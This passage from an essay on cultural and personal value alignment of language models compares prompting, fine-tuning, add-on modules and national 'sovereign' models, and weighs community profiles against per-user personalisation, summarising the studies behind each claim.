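*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids the second copy. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves this table unchanged and trains two narrow ones, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the narrow tables gives a full-size table of corrections, which the model adds to the original. The two narrow tables hold only 131,072 numbers, 0.8 percent as many as the original, but the corrections can combine only 16 independent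 patterns.

A fourth method has a general model draw on replies from smaller models, each trained on text from one community. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, cite a system of this kind called Modular Pluralism. The main model can summarise the smaller models' replies, use the one that suits the user, or weight them by the size of each community. Adding a community means training one more small model, but it can also increase the computation needed for each request. If the main model has 70 billion weights and each community model has 7 billion, using ten community models roughly doubles the computation. Using 200 multiplies it by 21, so with a long list of profiles the main model would have to select just a few of them.

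In cultural prompting, the developer adds a sentence to the prompt, such as "answer as a person from Thailand would", or a longer description of the value profile. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model serves everyone.

### Do regional models have regional values?

Local training might be worth its cost if it reliably produced local values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this for India by comparing six models made for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o and several that the Indian ones were built on.

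On the cultural map, none of the 12 models matched India on both axes. With the standard prompt, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was. Sarvam-M, the closest of the Indian models, was built on a model from the French company Mistral, and Mistral's original model was even closer to India.

The researchers also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. They measured how similar a model's answers were to those of each population, took the difference, and divided it by the distance between the two populations. If a model's similarity is 0.5 to Indians and 0.6 to Americans, and the populations are 0.5 apart, the result is −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2, meaning the model leans a fifth of the way from neutral to fully American. Sarvam-M leaned 22 percent of the way towards fully American, further than the Mistral model it was based on. With the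 standard prompt, no model leaned significantly towards India.

One of these questions asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India 53 percent thought so, compared with 17 percent in the United States. Sarvam-M's answer was closer to American opinion but more extreme. It gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, while 63 percent of Americans chose that answer.

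Training for India also did not reliably add knowledge of India. The table shows how often four Indian models and the models they were built from correctly answered 46 questions about Indian customs.

| Original model | Indian model built on it | Original's score | Indian model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Gajendra-7B | 57% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | Airavata-7B | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma-7B | Aryabhatta-8B | 50% | 53% |
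| Mistral-3.1-24B | Sarvam-M-24B | 81% | 79% |

On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35 percent, while its original model scored 61 percent. The comparison may be a little unfair to the Indian models, because Agarwal and colleagues tested versions of the originals that could already follow instructions, while Indian developers often started from versions that couldn't. Some of the drop may therefore come from poorer handling of the test format.

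Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data are the cause. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English examples into Hindi or other Indian languages. A translated guide to hosting Thanksgiving dinner may improve a model's Hindi, but it contains nothing about India. Training from scratch may not be enough either, because Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have trained that way, also leaned towards American opinion. Text that comes from the culture itself can still help. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites research in which training on text in a culture's dominant language made a model's responses fit that culture better.

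Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the differences matter in use by having 115 Indians write short texts, such as an essay on a favourite food, with or without a model's suggestions. Essays written with Sarvam-M resembled unaided Indian essays only slightly more than essays written with GPT-4o did. For foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. For festivals it usually suggested Diwali, but it suggested a barbecue to one participant who chose Independence Day.

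The finding for India also holds elsewhere, at least for knowledge. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table compares models made for each country or region with GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, a small American model.

| Questions | Local model | Local model's score | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
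|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% | 46% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% | 38% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% | 47% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% | 62% |

The Thai and Nordic models are fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and they did no better than the original. They scored below GPT-4o mostly because small models store less knowledge. But local training helped in Korea, where HyperClovaX easily beat two other large foreign models, Mistral-123B (57 percent) and Qwen2-72B (56 percent).

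Chae and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate the models' answers to everyday cultural questions. Typhoon's Thai scored 3 out of 5 for fluency and the original Llama's scored 1, so fine-tuning could make a model more fluent without improving its test score. These ratings are rough because there were only 15 raters for six languages. Both fine-tuned models were easier to trick into harmful answers than the original.

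The country where a model was developed isn't a dependable guide to its values either. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models and found that the two from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored further from China than from any of the other five countries in the study. Their scores differed from China's by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. The evidence is divided, though, as *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* concludes that models do reflect the values of the countries where they were developed.

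### Does the language bring the values with it?

A good multilingual model might adopt Danish values when someone writes to it in Danish. The language of each prompt would then determine the value profile, at no extra cost to the developer.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They had each model simulate a survey of several people on a topic, rather than asking for its own opinion, and counted the share of simulated respondents in favour. They then checked whether topics with high support in the simulated surveys also had high support in the World Values Survey.

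Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also had a better cultural fit in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the fit got worse as language skills improved. The best correlations with real opinion were only about 0.4. A model's consistency predicted its fit better than its language skills did, which makes sense because answers that change from one attempt to the next can't closely match real opinion.

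When the researchers wrote in Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. Three did so in Danish and none in Portuguese. These models are now old, but other studies also find that language has little effect. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* reports that changing the language of a request generally made no significant difference to the values in the response. When Agarwal and colleagues asked their opinion questions entirely in Hindi, only two models leaned significantly towards India, by 7 and 4 percent.

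Choosing a profile by the user's language would be crude even if it worked. Portuguese speakers in Brazil and Portugal would get the same profile, and so would an Australian and an Indian who writes in English.

### How far does an instruction get?

Naming the country works better than switching the language. Tao and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's models for 107 countries and territories. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, but no later study in this section covers as many places.

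| Model | Average distance without the instruction | With the instruction | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The improvement was clearest for Jordan. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian cut its distance from the country from 4.10 map units to 0.36, which is within even a half-unit tolerance. But telling it to answer as a Finn increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o also stopped closely matching Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland when it was given this kind of instruction.

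A developer can avoid these losses by testing the model against each country's survey data, with and without an instruction that names the country, and using the better version. Some countries, such as Finland, would keep the default model with no extra profile, while others, such as Jordan, would get the instruction.

Luther and Brown repeated the exercise with more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Every model answered Hofstede's 24 questions 50 times for each of six countries. They then added up the gaps between the model's scores and the country's on the six dimensions. Across the six countries combined, the instruction to imitate a country improved the fit of seven of the eight models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by about 24 percent. Llama 3.1 got worse overall, and its scores moved further from the country's in five of the six cases.

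The results differed widely between countries. Summed across all eight models, the distance fell by 22 percent for India, 19 percent for Japan, 17 percent for China and 13 percent for the United States, but rose by 4 percent for Iran and 14 percent for France. When told to be French, every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was 209 points from France and 60 from the United States.

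France is rich, Western and well documented, so a shortage of text about it probably doesn't explain why the instruction failed there. Perhaps the models treated "French" as generically Western, or perhaps Hofstede's dimensions describe France in ways that ordinary writing about the country doesn't reflect. Nobody could have predicted the failure from the country's prominence.

In the newest study, Yao and colleagues compared simulated communities with people they had recruited in four Asian countries. General models, regional models and models fine-tuned for a culture all matched the participants better when told whom to represent. None matched the full group as closely as small random samples of its members did. The simulated answers were nearly always closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. A developer who wants a model to reflect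 people's own values may therefore get one that reflects what they think their community values.

This fits Eriksson and colleagues' finding that leading models underestimate differences between societies. An instruction can only bring out what a model has already learned about a place, so naming more countries won't help if that knowledge is sparse or wrong.

### Can one trained model hold many profiles?

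Xu and colleagues compared prompting with training on the same model, Llama-3-8B, for 18 countries. Their method, CultureSPA, needs almost no outside data:

1. Start with 260 questions from the World Values Survey and have the model write about 13,000 similar ones.
2. Have the model answer each question with no country mentioned, and then again as a person from each of the 18 countries.
3. Keep the questions where naming the country changed the answer. This left 62,127 examples.
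4. Train the model to give those changed answers when someone names the country.

LoRA was used to train one version of the model on all 18 countries together and, for comparison, a separate version for each country. A model scores 100 if it gives every country's most common answer to every survey question.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction naming the country, no training | 66.22 |
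| Separate version for each country | 66.75 |
| One version for all 18 countries | 67.29 |
| Longer instruction that also asks for comparison with other cultures, no training | 67.50 |
| One version for all 18, longer instruction and five real survey answers | 69.11 |

One shared version of the model did slightly better than 18 separate ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model learns about each culture partly from its relations to the others, much as in partial pooling of survey data. The advantage depended on having enough data. With only a fifth of the examples, the separate versions did better (66.19 against 65.52).

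These differences are small. The scores in the table span less than three points, while the simplest instruction produced scores of 60 for Kenya and 73 for Canada. A better instruction also raised scores more than training did. The result is old by AI standards and covers one small model, but it doesn't support the idea that 18 profiles require 18 sets of weights.

CultureSPA is limited because the model learns from its own answers. Training made it use its existing picture of Ethiopia more readily, but that picture may be wrong. Ethiopia's score fell from 61.9 with the simple instruction alone to 60.5 with training. The five survey answers used in the best method did add outside information.

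### What would 10, 200 or 10,000 profiles cost?

Ten profiles might correspond roughly to the zones of the cultural map, 200 to countries, and 10,000 to cities or small communities. The comparison below uses a model with eight billion weights, the size of Llama-3-8B, which takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The layout for the add-on modules is hypothetical. It has 32 layers, each with four tables of the size described earlier, so a module holds 16.8 million numbers and takes up 34 megabytes. The instruction from Tao and colleagues is about 115 characters long.

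| What the developer needs | 10 profiles | 200 profiles | 10,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage with separate weights | 160 GB | 3.2 TB | 160 TB |
| Storage with one model and add-on modules | 16.3 GB | 22.7 GB | 352 GB |
| Storage for the instructions alone, beyond one 16 GB model | 1 KB | 23 KB | 1.2 MB |
| People to survey, at 150 per profile | 1,500 | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| Model answers to check, at 1,200 per profile | 12,000 | 240,000 | 12 million |

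Storing 10,000 separate models is the smallest problem, because they would fit on eight 20-terabyte hard drives. Running them is harder, because a model has to be in a chip's fast memory to answer quickly. Xu and colleagues trained on a single Nvidia A100, which has up to 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about four of these models and some working space. Keeping all 10,000 ready would therefore take 2,500 chips, even if most of the models had no users. One such chip could hold the shared model and about 1,000 modules. If the profiles are given as instructions, one copy of the model can serve all of them, and the number of chips depends only on the number of requests.

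If each separate model had 24 billion weights, like Sarvam-M, the models would take up three times as much space. Leading commercial models are probably far larger, although developers rarely publish their sizes.

Instructions add to the cost of every request because the model has to process them each time. One sentence adds little, but a detailed profile with survey answers might take 2,000 word fragments. With invented prices of one dollar per million fragments and $200 to train and test a module, the profile would add 0.2 cents to each request, and the module would become cheaper after 100,000 requests. A developer with 10,000 profiles might therefore train modules for the few hundred that people use most and write instructions for the rest.

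The last two rows of the table are the same for every delivery method. Yao and colleagues recruited at least 150 people in each community, and even that many leaves a typical error of about 4 percentage points on an evenly divided yes/no question. Luther and Brown collected 1,200 answers from a model to score it for one country. At those rates, 10,000 profiles would require 1.5 million survey respondents and 12 million model answers. Models can produce that many short answers without much trouble, but the survey would be several times the size of the World Values Survey. For long lists of profiles, surveying will probably become the limit before computing does.

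Generating training data with a model doesn't remove this limit. CultureSPA needs almost 13,000 model answers for each extra profile, or nearly 130 million for 10,000 profiles, and someone still has to ask people whether the results are right.

### What are national models for?

Governments and companies have started building national models anyway, often called *sovereign AI*. Chae and colleagues found no agreed definition of the term, but the projects usually involve domestic developers, local data and the promise of an alternative to the dominant English-centred models. The projects have different aims, only some of which concern values.

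The clearest aim of national and regional models is to serve local languages. India's BharatGen initiative emphasises Indian datasets that represent the country's many languages. AI Sweden has built models for the Nordic languages, and the Thai company SCBX developed Typhoon for Thai.

Other projects are mainly about control, meaning who owns a model, where it runs and who can change or withdraw it. Mistral presents itself as a champion of European data sovereignty and technological autonomy. The United Arab Emirates, with its Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia, with Project Transcendence, treat domestic AI as a strategic necessity.

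The cultural aim is often the vaguest. Singapore's SEA-LION project claims to embed Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, and the developers of Nanda, a Hindi model, promise a "culturally-aware AI era". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips these projects need, has argued that sovereign AI "codifies your culture". But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, developers have tested regional models mostly on language tasks. A fluency test can show whether a model writes good Hindi, but testing its values requires comparing its answers with those Indians give in surveys.

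These programmes also don't follow the boundaries that value surveys would suggest. SEA-LION covers a region with large Muslim, Buddhist and Catholic populations. A single model for India would cover regions that, by Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure, differ from one another about as much as India does from China. Both choices are sensible if the purpose is language or political control, but they don't establish how many value profiles are needed.

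Agarwal and colleagues describe the regional models they tested as prototypes, and report that companies including Sarvam in India and Sakana in Japan are building far larger ones. Larger models trained on more local text could do better, so the results for India show the risks of translated data and small models but don't predict how later models will perform.

### When are separate weights still needed?

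The best reason to change the weights is a gap in what the shared model has learned. If it can barely write Thai, no instruction will make it a good assistant for Thai speakers. Fine-tuning or adding a module may be enough to fill the gap, as Typhoon's better fluency suggests. Training from scratch makes sense only if the original model is so poor in a language, or so dominated by foreign text, that further training can't compensate. Agarwal and colleagues think further training may not make up for gaps in cultural knowledge, but nobody has yet tested this by training a large model mainly on Indian writing.

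Another reason to train a separate model is to remove the influence of certain views. *Cultural (In)Competence* notes that DeepSeek filtered text reflecting US-specific views out of the training data for its V2 model, and that the model then did worse on US-focused tests. Instructing a model to ignore such views can't undo their influence on everything else it learned. A similar problem arises if a model's earlier training makes it refuse a subject, as happened with two of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested.

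An organization that wants control over its value profile needs its own copy of a model, but doesn't necessarily need to train it separately. If the profile is only an instruction to another company's model, its effect can change whenever that company updates the model. A health ministry that can't accept this could download a model with openly published weights, run it on its own computers and leave it unchanged for years. It could still use instructions or modules to serve several profiles from that one copy.

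## Should subdivision stop at the community or go down to the individual?

One model can follow thousands of different instructions, so cost alone doesn't prevent a developer from giving every user a value profile. But values concern how people treat one another, so the profile that fits a person best may not lead to the best advice.

In an invented example, Nadia is 24 and lives with her parents in a large city. A company in another city has offered her a job, but her parents want her to stay at home until she marries. In her country, 65 percent of people think an unmarried daughter should follow her parents' wishes about this, compared with 35 percent in her city and two of the three people in her household. Nadia wants the job but also wants to keep her parents' trust, so she asks a model for advice. A model that follows the national majority would tell her to stay, one that follows the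 city's majority would tell her to go, and one that follows the household's majority would tell her to stay.

### Stopping at the community

Yao and colleagues argue for the community as the unit. They say that learning each user's values takes a lot of data from that user, and that individual preferences aren't enough to determine the right behaviour when it depends on relationships and shared expectations. If nearly everyone in a town takes an unexplained refusal as an insult, a guest who thinks it harmless still needs to know how the host will react. A single set of values for the whole world would also leave out such local expectations.

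Their dataset, Re3Culture, shows how a developer could learn a community's values from its members:

1. The researchers check that each person has a lasting tie to the community. They look at nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and the person's own sense of identity together.
2. They recruit people of different ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups, without claiming to match the exact make-up of the population.
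3. Participants fill in Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires.
4. They choose a topic, such as family or work, and write three to five rules about how people in their culture are expected to behave. They rank these by importance.
5. They choose a concrete question, rank the values that bear on it, write an answer, and list what a good answer should avoid.
6. They answer from two perspectives, once for what they believe their community expects and once for what they think themselves.

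The ranking of values changed with the topic. Across the four Asian communities in the study, self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity had more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). A general profile that describes Nadia's country as conformist could therefore mislead a model about a question like hers.

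The same answer can also rest on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first stressed accuracy, and the second stressed public safety and social order. They might disagree about an accurate report that causes unrest, and a developer who recorded only their answers wouldn't expect that.

Re3Culture may miss cultural differences that language models fail to reproduce, though. Models helped filter the questions before participants saw them, and the filter kept a question only if models gave different answers when playing different cultures.

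The dataset also contains the best evidence against stopping at the community. On Schwartz's values, demographic groups within a community differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as whole communities differed from one another (0.354). Some of the 0.306 is probably noise, because the subgroups are small. If individuals' scores had a standard deviation of 1, two random groups of 40 people would differ by about 0.18 by chance, compared with 0.09 for two groups of 150. But noise doesn't explain the whole difference, because samples drawn from a single subgroup matched the full community less well than random samples did.

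Yao and colleagues can reply that they keep each participant's answers and define the target as the community's whole distribution of judgments, rather than its average. This preserves the disagreement in the data, but it doesn't determine which answer a model should give Nadia. Her community's expectations are relevant because they help predict how her parents and neighbours will react, but that doesn't mean they should determine what she does.

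### Going down to the person

Since most variation in values lies between individuals, a profile for each person could remove misfit that no community profile can. Halpern and colleagues note that even raters who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare the choice to buying a suit. One off the rack may fit people of average build well, but a bespoke one fits better and can match unusual tastes. They also expect that more control over a model's behavior would give people more autonomy.

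Developers often try to personalise a model by giving it a few facts about the user, such as age and education. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this brings a model closer to the person or only to people of the same type. They took 1,000 respondents from the seventh round of the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five on each of 11 topics. Seven models predicted each person's answers under three conditions:

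- **No information:** the model gave its default answers.
- **Profile:** the model received the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.
- **Conversation:** the model saw a chat about careers or investments instead of the profile. GPT-5 had played the user, based on the same profile.

Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between a model's answers and the person's own, averaged over everyone. To measure how well the model preserved individual differences, they took each demographic group's median answer to every question as the group's centre. They then calculated the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to this centre than the person's own answers were, which they call the *homogenisation rate*. For example, if the centre is 5 on a ten-point question, the person answers 9 and the model says 6, the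 model has made the person look more typical of the group. For two random members of the same group, either is equally likely to be closer to the centre, so the human baseline is about 50 percent.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
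| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |

The profile made five of the seven models more accurate, but it also drew their answers towards the group. To test whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. With the real labels, the same five models had a higher homogenisation rate than in at least 95 percent of the shuffles for all six traits. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with a profile, yet its answers for 69 percent of people still moved towards their group. Within both the Llama and the Qwen2.5 families, the larger model homogenised more.

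Zhong and colleagues call this pattern "alignment by stereotyping", but some of it is unavoidable. If a model knows only that someone is a 45-year-old graduate in Europe, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer of such people. A model that always made this guess would have a homogenisation rate close to 100 percent. High rates therefore partly reflect how little a demographic profile reveals about a person.

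A low rate isn't always a good sign either. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, but Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model that small may have made too little use of the profile. The conversations lowered the rate for every model, but they left GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 less accurate than they had been with no information. These two models' answers became less like the group's without getting closer to the person's. That isn't surprising, because GPT-5 had worked from the demographic profile, and a chat about investments probably reveals little about someone's views on religion or family.

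The researchers also used 80 real conversations from PRISM, the collection of people's ratings of AI answers. In three of the four models tested, answers were further from the group's centre after a real conversation than with a profile, but this check didn't measure whether the answers were closer to the person. A developer who wants to fit individuals should therefore test how well a model predicts each person's own answers, and treat homogenisation as a warning sign.

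A demographic profile would replace the typical view in Nadia's country with the typical view of young urban graduates. This could be a better guess, but it still wouldn't show how much her parents' trust matters to her.

### How much does a model need to know about one person?

Advocates of personalisation can answer that a model should learn from what a person says and chooses. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) works out when this is efficient. Many systems describe each user by weights on shared features, such as how far an answer supports family duty. PALM does much the same with reward functions. The developer learns the shared features from everybody's choices, so each user's own data only have to determine the weights.

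This works well only if users differ in the right ways. Suppose everyone in the data who cares about family duty cares just as much about religion. Their choices then show the two features' combined effect on an answer's score, but not the effect of each. A model trained on these data could choose badly for a new user who cares about family duty but not religion. Kang's condition is that the weights users give to features must together cover every combination of features that could change which answer is best. With ten independent features, this takes at least ten users with suitably different weights.

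When the condition holds, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the average shortfall from each user's best answer. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth then takes a fixed number of extra comparisons, instead of ten times as many. When the condition fails, the total shortfall for some populations keeps growing as the system serves people.

Kang's theory doesn't give a fixed number of answers per user. In one simulation, ten artificial users made 400,000 comparisons, about 40,000 each, and mistakes became rare before the halfway point. A real system would need far fewer comparisons from each user if it had already learned the features from others. The theory also assumes that every user has one clearly best answer to each request, which may not hold for someone as torn as Nadia.

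Finding which of eight equally likely profiles fits a user takes at least three yes/no answers, because each answer can at best rule out half of the profiles that remain. With 1,024 profiles, it takes at least ten. If each answer is correct only 70 percent of the time, these minimums rise to about 25 and 84, according to information theory.

Ordinary feedback is even less informative. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one answer over another in PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11 percent mentioned agreement with their values, while 56 percent mentioned helpfulness. If one comparison in nine reveals anything about values, the minimums rise to about 220 and 740 comparisons. This may help explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal reward functions, even for users with more than 250 comparisons. Kang notes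 that some studies of personalisation report gains, while others find that ordinary models do as well or better.

Asking people directly what they value should take fewer answers. When participants in Re3Culture ranked the values behind their answers, a language model judged the ranking and the answer consistent in 95 percent of cases. Swapping the top two values lowered this to 85 percent, so the order mattered. If Nadia wrote that her parents' trust came first and the job second, the model could look for ways to take the job without breaking with them. The rankings carried over best to questions on the same topic, so she might have to rank her values again when she asked about religion or politics.

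This takes effort, and Kirk and colleagues warn that most of it may fall on minorities, because standard models suit them least. It also requires people to reveal private beliefs to a company, and Nadia might not want any record of what she thinks about her parents.

### Keeping the number of profiles small

Nadia's parents may use a model too. If hers encourages her to leave and theirs assures them that a good daughter stays, both sides will be more certain when they argue. One profile for the whole family would at least give them the same starting point.

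Halpern and colleagues have a similar worry about echo chambers and add that extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases and deepen polarisation. According to Kirk and colleagues, this could happen because language models already tend to echo the opinions implied in a request, and learning from a user's reactions could strengthen this tendency. On social media, people who mostly see opinions like their own come to overestimate how many others share them.

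But this concern is based largely on comparisons with social media and recommender systems, and Kirk and colleagues don't estimate how likely the harms are. Limiting the number of profiles wouldn't necessarily prevent those harms, because how a model handles disagreement may matter more than how many profiles exist. If a country had one religious and one secular profile, and neither presented the other side fairly, each group would get a one-sided account. A thousand profiles that all explained opposing views might divide people less.

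Kirk and colleagues propose limiting what personalisation may do rather than the number of profiles. The earlier paper *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) sets out three tiers of restrictions and requirements. States (or groups of states) and organisations would set the outer limits, and users could adapt the model within them. One possible rule is that a model may adopt Nadia's priorities but must not hide the arguments against her preferred choice. Kirk and colleagues accept that personalisation can include showing people a range of views.

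### One model that shows the range

A developer could also avoid choosing a profile by having one model present all the reasonable answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this *Overton pluralism*, after the political term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. They distinguish two kinds of answer:

- **Correct:** it's possible to verify the answer conclusively, or the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it.
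- **Reasonable:** there is some evidence for the answer but no proof, or a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add other restrictions, for example on safety.

A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer. A developer could find these answers by surveying a population, grouping similar replies, and keeping those with enough support. Nadia would read the reasons for staying, for going, and perhaps for some compromises. This treats her as able to decide, and it works even if the model has no information about her.

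Presenting several perspectives doesn't seem to require training separate models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even a single small model can learn to do it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that standard training is already compatible with this aim, because longer answers usually mention a few perspectives.

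However, the developer still has to decide which population to survey, which is again a choice about how finely to divide people. Suppose an answer needs 10 percent support to count as reasonable. If 12 percent of Nadia's city but only 4 percent of her country think she should leave without telling her parents, that answer counts as reasonable in a city survey but not in a national one. A single worldwide threshold would exclude views that are common in small countries.

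A list of views can also mislead if it gives a rare opinion the same space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled with this. Even an accurate list may not be enough for someone who asks what to do. The model could first use survey data to describe the range of views, then ask Nadia which considerations matter most to her and base its advice on her answer. This seems the best way to handle her case, because the advice wouldn't rest on her neighbours' views or on a guess about hers. It is less suitable for short tasks, such as drafting a polite refusal, where the model has to choose a single tone.

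### Who speaks for a group?

If a developer uses group profiles, someone has to decide who belongs to each group. The screening for Re3Culture selects people whose nationality, language, background and identity all indicate a lasting tie to the community. This makes sense for learning what a community shares, but it could exclude recent migrants, people of mixed background and members who no longer identify with the group. Some of these people will still receive the group's profile because of where they live or which language they use.

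The answers also depend on whether questions ask about people's own values or their community's. Yao and colleagues found that participants' own values resembled, but didn't match, what they thought their community valued. Beliefs about a community may exaggerate its most visible norms and lag behind changes in what people privately think. Suppose 60 percent of people in Nadia's country privately think that daughters should decide for themselves, but most believe that their neighbours disagree. A model that reported the supposed norm as the country's view would help that norm persist.

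Simulated members could make this worse. The models in Re3Culture imitated adults under 45 better than older adults. In Singapore, they also matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

A government may also claim to speak for its people. Gardels writes that China's internet regulator required AI-generated content to "embody core socialist values" and not to undermine national unity. When he asked the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would distort the country's models, Lee replied that cultural zones with different values would censor different things. But official rules show what the state permits, and only independent evidence from citizens can show whether they share the state's values.

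Even when everyone is asked, a minority's influence depends on how the developer combines the answers. Suppose a community is choosing between three pieces of advice for women like Nadia: stay at home, take the job but come home every weekend, or take the job without that condition. Fifty-five percent of its members rank the options in that order. The other 45 percent rank the weekend compromise first, taking the job without the condition second, and staying at home last.

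According to a survey by Halpern and colleagues, a standard reward function ideally ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. But many developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, and the ranking then depends on how many of these contests an answer wins. The results are different:

| Advice | Average support against the other two | Majority contests won |
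|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 55% | 2 |
| Take the job, come home at weekends | 72.5% | 1 |
| Go | 22.5% | 0 |

The first method favours the compromise. The second favours staying at home, just as it would if the 45 percent didn't exist. But the first method doesn't always protect a minority. If the 45 percent ranked going above the compromise, both methods would favour staying at home.

When a developer gives everyone in a community the majority's profile, dissenters get advice that conflicts with their values, and the model may present it as the view of their own culture. Such advice could be harder to challenge than advice that is obviously foreign. Letting people switch profiles would help, but only if they know about the alternatives and can switch without their family or government finding out.

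### A floor under every profile

Most of these proposals include limits that no profile may cross. Sorensen and colleagues want to let people customise models within guardrails, and suggest ruling out hate speech, for example. Such shared minimum rights would protect dissenters from their own group's profile. They might require a model to tell Nadia what the law allows, keep her questions private and refuse to help anyone force her into a marriage.

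But people also disagree about rights. Gardels extends his argument about the good life to the rights that follow from it. People may accept that a model shouldn't help with violence but disagree about whether threatening to disown a daughter is coercion. They may disagree even more about a rule that every adult woman should decide for herself where to live. Some people consider this a basic right, while others consider it a foreign value that a local profile should replace.

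If the rules shared by all profiles needed every group's agreement, there would be fewer such rules as the number of profiles grew. Suppose each group has a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposed rule, independently of the others. The chance that every group accepts it is about 90 percent with ten groups, but only 13 percent with 200. Groups' views are actually related, so agreement would be more common than these figures suggest. But with a profile for every person, someone would object to almost any rule.

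Fine subdivision therefore makes it more important that some authority can set the floor without unanimous consent. Kirk and colleagues leave open who should decide on the limits. National laws are an obvious source, but a government that restricts women's movement could write that restriction into the floor. An international standard could prevent this only if it took priority over national law, and some governments would reject it for that reason. A company could impose its own rules worldwide, but its developers would then be choosing values for people who had no say. Limiting the floor to a few serious harms, such as violence and forced marriage, would reduce the number of disputes, but the answer to Nadia's question would still depend on which profile she received.
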